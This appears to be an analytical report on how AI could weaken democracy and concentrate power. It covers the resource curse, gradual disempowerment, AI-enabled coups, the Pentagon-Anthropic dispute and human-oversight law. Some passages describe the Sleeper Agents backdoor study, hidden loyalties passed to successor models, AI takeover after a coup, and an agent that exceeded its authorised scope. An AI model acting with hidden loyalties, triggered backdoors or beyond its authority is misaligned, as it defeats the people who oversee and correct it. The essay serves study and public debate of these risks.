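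Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil's harmful effect appeared only from about 1980. Before the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil, so rulers had less of it to spend on staying in power. Many governments then nationalised their oil industries. If Andersen and Ross are right, the political effect of AI may depend on whether the money goes to governments, private companies or the public.

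Norway is the standard counterexample to the resource curse, the theory that resource wealth harms a country's politics or economy. It was already a well-established democracy when companies found large amounts of oil there in 1969. The government saves its oil income in a public fund and tries to spend no more than the expected return, about 3 per cent of the fund a year. Norway shows that a democracy can handle a windfall, but because it also taxes wages heavily and needs most of its adults to work, it is not evidence that a democracy can survive when the government no longer needs its people.

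Other oil states show how differently rulers can treat people whose taxes they don't need. Kuwait pays for its citizens' health care and doesn't tax their incomes, but its emir suspended parliament in 2024. In Equatorial Guinea, most people stayed poor while the ruling family grew rich from oil. Kuwait's citizens are closer to relative disempowerment, and Equatorial Guinea's to absolute disempowerment.

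AI could have a stronger effect than oil if it replaced the soldiers, officials and teachers whom rentier states still need. But the effect could also be weaker, because much of the income from AI will probably go to countries that, like Norway, were democracies before the money arrived. The mixed evidence suggests that existing institutions affect the outcome at least as much as the source of a government's revenue.

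### The intelligence curse and the history of democracy

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) applies the comparison with oil to companies as well as governments. The intelligence curse is that powerful actors lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people once AI can do the work. A company that earns its money from AI has no reason to train an apprentice, and a government that taxes AI gains less from paying for schools. The essays describe "pyramid replacement", in which a company first stops hiring junior staff and then lays off people at higher and higher levels. They also warn that today's distribution of power could become permanent, because people without capital could no longer rise through talent and hard work.

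Governments and companies would not necessarily stop caring about people if they lost an incentive to do so, Drago said on the Limitless Podcast. Many countries pay for the education of severely disabled children who will never repay the cost in taxes, because voters think it is right. AI could also make good teaching and health care so cheap that a government would need only a weak reason to provide them. People are most at risk when they need something expensive, such as land, that the government wants for other uses.

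In *Is democracy a fad?*, Garfinkel (2021) gives a historical reason for worry. Democracy was rare for most of recorded history. Some small states, such as ancient Greek cities, had democratic institutions but tended to lose them as they expanded or came under the control of larger states. Democracy became common only in the last two centuries, and industrialisation may have helped by making ordinary people's labour more valuable.

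Automation could reverse this by making workers less valuable to the elite and democracy more expensive for them. If most income goes to the owners of machines, most voters gain from taxing those owners heavily, so the owners have more reason to resist majority rule. Garfinkel considers it a serious possibility that dictatorship will again become the usual form of government.

We can't judge from the historical argument how likely this is, because industrial work spread alongside literacy, mass war and new ideas about equality, and it is hard to know which mattered most. India has held competitive elections for most of the time since independence, although for decades most of its people worked in farming. Democracy seems able to survive without an industrial economy, so the loss of industrial jobs might not destroy it.

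### How economic power becomes political power

Large companies could gain political influence long before AI replaces most workers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to move decisions to company headquarters. They warn that this could also centralise political power and weaken the incentive to invest in people's skills. Economic power could become political power through lobbying, control of information and a decline in civic skills.

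A company that dominates its industry gains more from lobbying than one with many rivals. Suppose a change in the law would take $1 from each of 100 million people and give an industry the $100 million. Hardly anyone would campaign to save a dollar. If fifty equal firms shared the gain, each would receive $2 million and might leave the lobbying to the others, but a single firm would receive all of it and could profitably spend tens of millions. AI may also make lobbying cheaper. Etzioni's *Does AI bolster or undercut democracy?* cites the security expert Bruce Schneier's prediction that AI will optimise lobbying and draft "micro-legislation", tiny provisions that are easy to overlook. Campaign groups could use the same tools to find these provisions, but would usually have less money to fight them.

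A company can also influence what people know. If half a country's voters asked the same AI assistant to explain a tax bill, the assistant's owner could affect the vote by deciding which facts it mentioned first. Older forms of manipulation have done less damage than many people feared. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* cites research that classified about 20 per cent of accounts discussing major events on the social network X as bots, and 43 per cent during the 2020 American election, but notes that democratic institutions have not collapsed. Still, the owner of a trusted assistant would have more influence over each voter than the operator of a crude bot.

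People would find it harder to respond if their civic skills were weaker. In *Voice and Equality* (1995), Sidney Verba, Kay Schlozman and Henry Brady found that Americans learn many political skills outside politics, for example by running meetings and writing letters at work or in church. A union organiser who has negotiated with an employer can use the same skills with a government minister. If fewer people had jobs, fewer would learn these skills at work, but some would have more time for clubs and campaigns, where they could also learn them, so the overall effect is uncertain.

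Researchers disagree about how serious these pressures are. According to Etzioni, Acemoglu warned in February 2026 that American democracy would not survive the present path of job losses and rising inequality. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, also expects social tension in rich democracies but thinks economic growth and capable governments may limit the damage. Who is right depends largely on whether governments act while most voters still have enough influence to make them.

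### Votes, property and pensions

Millions of people already have influence without anyone needing their work. A retired teacher has a vote, savings and a state pension, and her government can't lawfully take them away just because she has stopped teaching. Pensioners are so powerful in many democracies that politicians hesitate to cut their benefits. If everyone lived as pensioners do, people might keep control of the state and have more free time.

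The teacher depends partly on people who work, who pay for her pension and have reason to protect it because they expect one themselves. If almost nobody worked, her pension would depend on the owners of AI or on a government that taxed them. She would still legally own her savings but, as now, would rely on the state to protect them. A worker who loses her savings today can rebuild them from her wages, but a person who lived only on capital would have no wages to rebuild from.

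Institutions can outlast the conditions that created them. Britain ended conscription in the early 1960s, but nobody lost the vote. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in 1997 that no democracy had collapsed in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975, and there have been few exceptions since. That record is encouraging for today's rich democracies, but all of them needed workers and taxpayers throughout the period, so it can't show what would happen if they no longer needed either.

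Formal rights can also outlast the power that once came with them. British tax officials still work for His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king doesn't decide how much they collect or how the government spends it. Citizens could similarly keep their votes and shares while AI systems and a few officials made the decisions. But British history also suggests that people often notice and resist when they are losing power. Parliament fought and executed Charles I, and James II fled the country after an invasion.

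### Whether everyone would lose influence

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Tom Davidson argues that a few people would probably keep their power. If AI replaced all human work and earned no wages, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are people, and they could use AI to invest it. Even if AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax them. Suppose workers receive 60 of an economy's 100 units of income and owners 40. If automation ends all wages and raises total income to 300, owners receive all 300. People still receive all the income, but a worker who owned nothing now depends on charity or the state.

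Davidson therefore expects power to become concentrated rather than everyone to lose it. He doubts that the few people who lead powerful states and AI companies would compete so hard that they lost control, especially if truthful AI advisers warned them. He guesses that a future in which AI does what people intend but all humans still lose power is ten times less likely than either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by AI with harmful aims of its own. The figure comes from notes he calls very rough and is best read as his opinion. Most people might find power concentration and the disempowerment of everyone much the same, since they would have little influence in either case.

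Kulveit's post offers a partial answer. Companies and governments will build the most capable AI, so it will probably serve their institutional aims rather than those of any particular person. A chief executive may want to slow down but find that the company's AI keeps pursuing profit and that she would lose her job if she overruled it. But she and the board could still change its aims if they agreed. The argument is incomplete without a reason why they wouldn't, such as a rival they don't trust.

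Davidson himself suggests a way this could happen. About twenty leading AI companies compete, and customers choose systems that flatter them and play down distant risks. People begin to think it is fine for AI to use resources for its own purposes. Those who disagree use AI less, so they own a shrinking share of the economy. Davidson finds this possible but unconvincing, because it requires many people to keep making the same mistake for years even though better advice is available.

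The economist Tyler Cowen makes a different objection in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025). He argues that a single person already has almost no bargaining power against the rest of society, yet others rarely band together to exploit her. He expects AI systems to be too divided to unite against humans, and thinks cheap copies of leading models will help keep ownership widely spread. Wide ownership would protect many people. But a single person is safe partly because she belongs to a large group whose work everyone needs and whose members want the same legal protections. AI could make that group's work unnecessary, and governments and firms could then neglect its members without any conspiracy.

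### Resistance and recovery

People might also fight back well before they lost their influence. Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues treat the public as onlookers, although new technology has often caused organised conflict. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. American film and television writers went on strike in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that AI threatens many highly skilled workers, who may organise more effectively than earlier groups did. Jedlička also argues that the results will differ between the European Union, China and the United States because their institutions differ.

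These examples suggest that a smooth, worldwide loss of influence is less likely. They also support part of the argument that Jedlička criticises. The writers won because the studios still needed scripts, so their success depended on implicit control. The machine-breakers were easier to replace, and the British government sent thousands of soldiers against them. Resistance will probably work best while employers and governments still need the people who resist.

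*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that even a serious loss of influence permanently disempowers people only if they have also lost every realistic means of regaining it, and that depending on AI does not necessarily remove those means. A city that automated its buses but kept enough trained drivers could still take back control of the buses. Similarly, a country could keep officials who know how to run its services without AI.

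Davidson thinks a gradual process gives people time to understand the problem and respond to it, perhaps with help from better AI, so he sees less need to work on it now. That is reasonable in one respect, since people will understand automated economies better once they have seen one, but they may have less bargaining power by then. In the example of the ruler with revenue of 100, people who demand a lasting legal right while the ruler depends on them for 60 can get it at a cost to him of 20. If they wait until he depends on them for only 10, they may know exactly what to ask for, but he has no financial reason to agree.

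## How replacing officials and soldiers with AI could help a few people take or keep power

A ruler who no longer needed most people's taxes would still need soldiers and officials to carry out his orders, and they can refuse. If AI systems replaced them, he would need only the systems to obey. This danger comes from people deliberately using AI to take or keep power, unlike gradual disempowerment, which could happen without anyone wanting it.

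### Why orders that need many people can fail

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, which could end martial law by a majority vote. Commanders later testified that Yoon had ordered them to drag lawmakers out of the building, which he denied. The head of the special forces did not carry out the order, and a colonel from the capital's defence command told reinforcements to stop before they crossed the river. Within about three hours, 190 lawmakers had entered the building and voted unanimously to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited the quick vote to protesters and to soldiers and police who had carried out their duties half-heartedly.

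Officials can also refuse orders. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist politician, chancellor of Germany. Senior civil servants would not work for him, the central bank would not pay out money on his orders, and a general strike shut down the city. He gave up after four days. But army leaders had also refused to defend the elected government against the rebels, so the freedom to refuse orders doesn't always protect democracy.

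One refusal can lead to many others. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that officers facing a coup mostly want to end up on the same side as everyone else. Suppose an officer gains *G* if he joins a coup that succeeds, loses *L* if he joins one that fails, and gets nothing if he stays out. If he thinks the chance of success is *p*, he joins when *pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, which means

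*p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*).

Suppose a man asked to join a coup expects promotion if it succeeds and prison if it fails. If prison would be nine times as bad for him as promotion would be good, he joins only if he thinks the coup is at least 90 per cent likely to succeed. When a few colleagues visibly refuse, his estimate and everyone else's fall below 90 per cent.

The number of people a plan needs also matters. Suppose each person has a 2 per cent chance of refusing publicly or warning someone. The chance that nobody does is about 1 in 24,000 with 500 people and 82 per cent with ten. These figures assume that people choose independently, and real plotters pick people they trust, but a plan that needs fewer people is still much less likely to meet a refusal.

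Refusing an order often fails to stop it when the leader can find someone else to carry it out. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian declined to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The Chinese army replaced him, and his soldiers and others entered the city.

### Loyal systems, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this check by doing the work of the people whose cooperation a coup now requires. The plotters could be a head of state, military commanders or the leaders of an AI company. The paper identifies three risk factors.

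The first way is to build AI that is loyal to one leader. American soldiers swear an oath to the constitution, but a government could build military and administrative systems that obey the president instead. It could do this openly, because obedience to the commander-in-chief sounds like ordinary military discipline. The systems would only need to replace enough soldiers that the rest could no longer stop an order by refusing it.

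Hidden loyalties are the second risk factor. A system might appear to serve an army or a ministry while secretly favouring someone else, such as an executive at the company that built it. If AI systems helped to build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. Researchers have shown that training can hide behaviour of this general kind. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write sound code when the instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. In a later exercise at Anthropic, three of four teams found a goal that researchers had hidden in a model. The fourth team could only put questions to the model, while the others could also examine its inner workings and training data. Many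 government departments that buy AI as a service can also only put questions to the model.

The third risk factor is exclusive access. If a few people at one company or government project had AI systems far better than anyone else's, they could run vast numbers of copies to plan, persuade and develop weapons, while their opponents would have no equally capable advisers. Exclusive access also makes hidden loyalties easier to create, because few outsiders can check for them. A president whose AI systems were openly loyal might not need exclusive access or hidden loyalties to take or keep power.

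The argument depends on AI that can do most of what officials and soldiers do. Current agents still fail at many office tasks that take a person a few hours. Soldiers also guard buildings and hold streets, which software can't do without many robots or drones. There have been no AI-enabled coups to base a probability on, so any estimate is a judgement, including Davidson's guess that power concentration is much more likely than everyone losing influence.

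### A president who directs agencies through AI

A leader could also gain power over officials lawfully. Rozenshtein's lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025) applies this idea to the American presidency. Under unitary executive theory, the constitution gives all executive power to the president, who may therefore direct every official in the executive branch. But no president can supervise the branch's roughly two million civilian employees. DiNapoli's reply to the lecture (2026) quotes Rozenshtein's view that the real constraint on presidents "has always been practical, not constitutional".

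Rozenshtein describes five ways in which AI could weaken that constraint. Congress might grant broad emergency powers to deal with crises that AI causes. Software could enforce laws almost perfectly. Presidents could use AI to flood the public with propaganda. Oversight of national security could weaken as AI speeds up the work. Finally, a president could use AI to direct the agencies in practice as well as in theory.

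Many people break some minor rule about taxes, permits or paperwork, but inspectors have time to pursue only a few of them. If software found every breach, the government would have a lawful reason to penalise almost any business owner, and a president could have his critics penalised first.

A president could also use AI to control agencies directly. Suppose an agency decides 100,000 permit applications a year and White House aides have time to read 100, so the agency's staff effectively settle the rest. An AI system given the president's wishes could review all 100,000 decisions and change or return any that depart from them. This would give the president more authority over the agency, but he would then depend on whoever set up the system, because he couldn't read 100,000 files to check its work. DiNapoli adds that a model centred on the Oval Office could affect official records, which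 courts and Congress use to find out afterwards who decided what.

There is a democratic case for this kind of control. Voters choose the president but not the staff of the permit office, so an official who delays a lawful policy because she dislikes it is obstructing the voters. But the same official can also delay an unlawful policy, and a system that obeys every instruction removes both kinds of delay. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, expect AI to replace federal staff under this administration or a future one.

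### Concentration without a coup

Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, also wrote the 80,000 Hours profile with the fictional council that quietly overrules a president. In that profile, power becomes concentrated through business growth, influence over officials and control of information, without anyone seizing parliament by force. A company could, for example, outgrow the rest of the economy. If it started with 1 per cent of the world's income and grew by 30 per cent a year while the rest of the economy grew by 3 per cent, it would have half of the total after about twenty years.

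Growth alone is unlikely to give the company complete control, because governments would have most of those twenty years to tax it or break it up. But soldiers and officials can't stop this process the way they stopped Yoon and Kapp, because nobody gives them an obviously wrong order, and an official who renews a contract with the best supplier is doing her job properly.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

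A dispute in 2026 between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested who sets the rules for a state's AI. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enabled new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address.

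On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He called its concerns understandable but said that other suppliers had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over his department. If Anthropic refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use an emergency law to make it supply Claude without the limits. As the court later pointed out, Hegseth was treating the company as both essential and a danger to national security. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing any business with it.

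Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. The judge wrote that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not retaliate. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel order excluding Anthropic from the Pentagon's supply chain. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the two cases involved different laws. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person", so the majority did not require hostile intent. The majority also found that the order responded to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not to its public statements. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope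 Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority accepted that the Pentagon reasonably feared people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge thought that this law also required malicious intent.

In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling would let the government punish companies for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse, a lawyer, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018, though three is a small number to judge from (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive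 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Unless Anthropic wins, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts.

Anthropic had less power over the Pentagon than the word "veto" suggests. Its two limits were written into the contract, but it could not enforce them through the software or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. If an officer had used the model to track protesters, the company might never have known. The appeals court was also concerned with the model's training, however. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority found it sufficient that Anthropic trained Claude and could in theory send out updates. A refusal that comes from training works even when nobody at the company is watching, so it is a stronger limit than a contract and would worry a general more.

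Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon's position. He argues that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but creates dangerous uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses of a product the armed forces depend on. Voters can remove a president but have no say over who runs Anthropic. However, under an "all lawful uses" clause, the government's own lawyers usually make the first decision about what is lawful, and any use the law doesn't address is unrestricted. Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, blames the dispute on how AI is governed. If Congress had written rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons, they would have applied to every supplier and president. Without them, the limits on the state's use of AI depended on which company won the contract.

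### Rival developers and rival states

The simplest objection to *AI-Enabled Coups* is that several companies and countries are building advanced AI, so nobody will have exclusive access for long. If the second-best system is only a few months behind, plotters would have little time to act, and their opponents could use rival systems to discover or resist the plot. Competing companies also have a commercial reason to look for hidden loyalties in one another's products.

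This objection is strongest when applied to a coup by one company. It is weaker when applied to a head of state, who can buy from all the AI companies. Competition among suppliers helped Hegseth, who could tell Anthropic that other companies were ready to work without its limits. If nine out of ten suppliers insisted on a limit, a government could still buy from the tenth, provided that company's system was good enough.

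Foreign states might deter a coup that threatened them, but they have often tolerated coups abroad and sometimes supported them, as the United States and Britain did in Iran in 1953. Rivalry between states can also increase the danger, because a government that fears another country's automated army has a reason to build its own quickly and to remove anything that might delay an order.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

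AI systems could be better than people at refusing orders, because they have no career to protect and don't face the risk of prison or the harm to family that a soldier may face for disobeying. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic compares the model to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and asks it to refuse to help anyone take power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. The constitution applies to the company's general models, but Anthropic also trains some specialised models that don't fully fit it. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and others, argues more broadly that developers should design AI agents to obey the law even when their users want them to break it, especially when the agents work for governments.

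Somebody still has to decide what counts as unlawful. If an AI system accepts government lawyers' opinions, a leader who appoints compliant lawyers controls the system. In 2002, for example, US Justice Department lawyers approved brutal interrogation methods in opinions the department later withdrew. If the system relies on its own reading of the law, its developer has influenced that reading through training, so a company may end up limiting what an elected government can do. Waiting for the courts avoids both problems but can take far too long. Anthropic waited six months for its first final ruling, and a month later another court reached the opposite result on the same facts.

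A narrower rule might work better. The system could follow orders in doubtful cases and refuse only flagrantly illegal ones, such as orders to remove lawmakers to prevent a vote or to ignore a court's final judgment. Reasonable lawyers of any party would agree on most of these cases. But the system would still have to recognise them, and a plotter could split an order into parts that look innocent. One copy of the system might close a road for repairs while another cancels the trains, and neither would have information that lawmakers were on their way to a vote. A human colonel can also miss the purpose of an order, but he can see for himself what is happening around him.

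Among a thousand soldiers, some will refuse almost any terrible order, but a thousand copies of the same AI model will tend to respond the same way. A model that reliably refuses such orders would therefore be a stronger barrier than a human army, but it would be no barrier if someone had altered it to obey.

The Washington ruling makes this safeguard harder to adopt. If the government may exclude a supplier because its model might refuse during an operation, companies that want defence contracts have a reason to train their models not to refuse. The Pentagon's concern is serious, since a model that wrongly refused to help intercept a missile could get people killed. The ruling didn't concern an order to seize power, but a company can't easily build a model that refuses such orders and also promise that it will never refuse a proper order by mistake.

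### Rulers misled by their own systems

AI may also serve autocrats badly. In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue that autocrats lack the feedback that elections, courts and a free press provide, and that AI can't replace this feedback because it learns from data that fear and censorship have already distorted. A ruler may think the system gives him an objective view of his country when its output reflects what people felt safe saying.

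Suppose 40 per cent of people oppose a ruler, but three-quarters of those opponents hide it. An AI system that learns from public posts would measure opposition at 10 per cent. If the ruler then arrests some critics and the rest grow more careful, the measured figure may fall to 5 per cent while real opposition rises to 50. He concludes that the arrests worked and orders more. Officials can add to the error if the system rates them on the results they report, because this gives them a reason to exaggerate. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials greatly exaggerated their harvests, the state took grain on the basis of these reports, and tens of millions of people starved.

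People who praise the government online may reveal their real views in private messages or by moving their savings abroad, so an autocrat who uses AI to watch everything might be better informed than one who reads only public posts. He would still have trouble learning that his own policy caused their discontent if the people who built his system were afraid to let it show this. Farrell, Newman and Wallace think such misinformed rulers become more dangerous rather than losing power. A misled autocrat with obedient machines could start a disastrous war and stay in power through it, whereas human officers might have removed him.

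### Whether the systems would obey anyone

Plotters could rely on AI only if it did what they asked, and current systems don't always stay within the authority their users give them. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters, which cited the *Wall Street Journal*. If asked to repair one program, an agent with this fault might also change another without permission because that makes the repair easier. The decision is evidence that a leading developer could not yet make its newest model dependable, but also that it tested for the problem and was willing to delay the release. Withholding a model from the public doesn't by itself reduce the risk of exclusive access, since a company can keep using a model it doesn't sell.

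Judges in the Anthropic case worried about the same weakness. At a hearing in May, Judge Katsas called the model "still unpredictable" and Judge Rao called it a "black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They treated this as a reason to let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic. But the California court recorded the government's admission that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other such model, so the Pentagon would face much the same uncertainty with any supplier.

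Unreliable AI can be as bad for a plotter as reluctant people. Suppose ten plotters, each with the same 2 per cent chance of giving the plan away as before, use AI for a thousand tasks. If the AI does something unauthorised and noticeable in one task in a hundred, the chance that nothing goes wrong is about 1 in 28,000, no better than with 500 human accomplices. At one task in a thousand, the chance rises to 30 per cent. A moderate improvement in reliability could therefore remove most of the protection that unreliable AI provides, and a plotter who overestimated the AI might go ahead before it was reliable enough.

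Unreliable AI could also turn a human coup into an AI takeover. A comment on the forum post of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust AI systems to seize power, and couldn't easily use people to control those systems at the same time. If the systems had aims of their own, they could keep the power they seized. The comment adds that if they did hand it to the plotters, this would be evidence that developers had learned to make AI follow instructions.

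Developers will keep working on making AI agents stay within their instructions, because customers want this. An agent that never exceeds its instructions is safer in a hospital or a bank, but it is also more useful to a leader who wants to ignore a court, unless its limits also apply to him.

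## Which decisions should stay with people, and what rules could keep them there

A developer can build limits into an AI system, but a powerful customer can get them removed unless the law forbids it. Laws that keep people in charge have drawbacks, because human reviewers cost money, work slowly and make mistakes of their own. Whether such laws are worthwhile depends partly on whether people would lose anything by handing decisions to an AI that decided better than they do.

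### If AI decided better

*The Threat of Algocracy* (Danaher, 2016) argues that claimants could still lose something if a system decided disability claims in a minute and made half as many errors as caseworkers. Algocracy is government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions, and so limit how people can take part in them. Public decisions can take away people's money or liberty, so whoever makes them needs legitimacy, meaning a right to impose them. Some philosophers judge legitimacy by results alone and others by procedure alone, but Danaher counts both. Cruelty to witnesses would be wrong even if it made verdicts more accurate, and a respectful procedure would still be poor if it led to bad decisions.

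He argues that a legitimate procedure must let people understand and take part in it, and that growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder. He adapts the philosopher David Estlund's argument against rule by those who know best. Estlund thinks that even if experts make better decisions, they owe everyone else reasons that people can follow.

Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item wherever there is space. The workers know that this saves space and time, but they can't find a book without the software. A tax office could end up in the same position. Danaher thinks taxpayers need to know not just that a program picks out likely evaders, but enough about the factors it uses to challenge them. They often can't find this out, because the factors are trade secrets, the program learned its own rules, or the decision came from several programs working together.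 Algorithms may also catch more evaders and show less prejudice than officials, so Danaher doesn't conclude that governments should give them up. But he sees no good way to resolve the trade-off between these benefits and people's ability to understand and challenge decisions.

One reply is that citizens already can't follow much of what experts do; few could explain how a central bank sets interest rates. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity, reverse engineering, and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) points out that bureaucracies create obscurity too. Chomanski (2022) argues that most voters sensibly don't study policy, since one vote rarely changes anything, and that officials' stated reasons can be misleading. In one study of American bail hearings, judges cited many considerations but in practice followed the prosecutor's recommendation.

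Chomanski also imagines a queen who judges criminal cases and becomes more accurate through an intuition she can't explain. If we would welcome this, he argues, we should also accept her deferring to an equally accurate adviser who gives no reasons. Danaher answers such replies by arguing that dependence on experts is a compromise, not something to cherish, and that algorithms could widen the gap between experts and everyone else.

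The reply refutes the idea that every citizen must understand every decision, but it is weaker against the idea that somebody must answer for each one. A voter who can't follow a central bank's model can still listen to its critics and support a government that will appoint a different governor. The story of the queen also depends on auditors knowing which verdicts were correct. Nobody could audit a national budget that way, because people who disagree about spending on hospitals and roads also disagree about what a correct budget would be.

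Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that obscurity makes rule by algorithm illegitimate only when it leads to violations of people's rights or of duties owed to them. Zeynep Pamuk, in *Beyond transparency*, worries that publishing how a system works leaves people dependent on the experts who interpret it. She wants explanations that help the public scrutinise power and assign responsibility. Someone whose claim is refused may care less about how the program works than about who chose its rules and who can change them.

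### What people say they would accept

The share of people who would accept AI in place of politicians depends heavily on the question. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) reported that a quarter of Europeans in one survey would prefer AI to make policy decisions. In Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power*, 41 per cent of likely American voters aged 18 to 39 supported a proposal to take power from most human lawmakers and let an advanced AI system control most public policy decisions, while 49 per cent opposed it and 10 per cent were unsure.

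The Heartland Institute, a free-market campaign group, helped run that poll of 1,496 people in the autumn of 2025. According to Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2025), the pollsters first told people that many Americans were unhappy with their officials, then asked them to suppose that AI continued to improve. This introduction probably raised support.

The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that surveys people around the world, reports that 36.6 per cent agree that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* gives nearly 38 per cent for an earlier round, with 1,052 participants in 68 countries. (The project's review of the year, *Democracy and AI*, reports that 58 per cent agree with a similar statement about local representatives. That may be a slip, since its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* gives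 58 per cent as the share of people who trust chatbots more than their representatives.) People can believe that AI would decide better without wanting it to have the power, and only 28 per cent in the project's surveys thought that an AI system should override rules or authorities when it calculates a better outcome.

People seem more comfortable with AI as an assistant than as a decision-maker. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* describes surveys in Britain and Japan in which people were open to members of parliament using AI as a tool but strongly resisted letting it make democratic decisions. A Quinnipiac University poll (2026) found that most Americans would want a person involved in reading medical scans even if AI had proved more accurate.

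None of this settles whether rule by AI would be legitimate. *Legitimate power, illegitimate automation* argues that researchers often confuse legitimacy with public acceptance, fairness or accuracy. A popular ruler may have no right to rule, and a majority that handed its decisions to AI would also be deciding for the minority and for people too young to vote.

### Which decisions to protect

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must also remain open to change. On this definition, people can lose control of details while keeping it at a higher level. A city can let AI choose the school caterer and remain in control if the council still decides how much weight to give nutrition. But if parents complained and the council could no longer change that weight, it would have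 lost control, even though the software was doing exactly what the council had asked.

The case for human control is strongest for decisions that set aims or determine who can change or remove the system, such as the main choices in a budget, the rules for elections, the appointment of judges and the use of force against citizens. People who face prison or the loss of their income should also be able to reach someone with the authority and information to reverse the decision. The case is weaker for choosing a delivery route or timing a share purchase, where people can measure the result and easily correct a mistake.

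Small decisions can still add up to a policy. If software refuses slightly more claims in poor districts than elsewhere, no single refusal will reveal the pattern. A legislature that delegates such decisions needs regular figures on all of them and the power to change the rule the software applies.

### Duties of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets out the most detailed legal duty to keep people in control of AI decisions. It covers "high-risk" systems, including many that assess people for benefits, loans, jobs or asylum. Suppliers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, interpret their results, override them and stop the system. Organisations that use them must assign this oversight to people with training and authority. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*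 (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The list of high-risk uses leaves out many decisions that determine who holds power. It doesn't generally cover how a ministry ranks spending bids, who wins a public contract or how a fund votes its shares. An older European right, now in the General Data Protection Regulation, protects people from important decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an official's quick signature might seem enough to avoid it. In 2023 the European Court of Justice narrowed this gap by ruling that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on the score.

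In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 oversight policies and research on how people work with algorithms. He concluded that reviewers often can't do what the policies expect, because they accept wrong advice and overrule correct advice. He also found that the policies can make things worse by giving agencies an excuse to use flawed systems and someone to blame when those systems fail. Review can work, as it did when the child-protection staff in Pennsylvania resisted faulty scores, but they had good information of their own.

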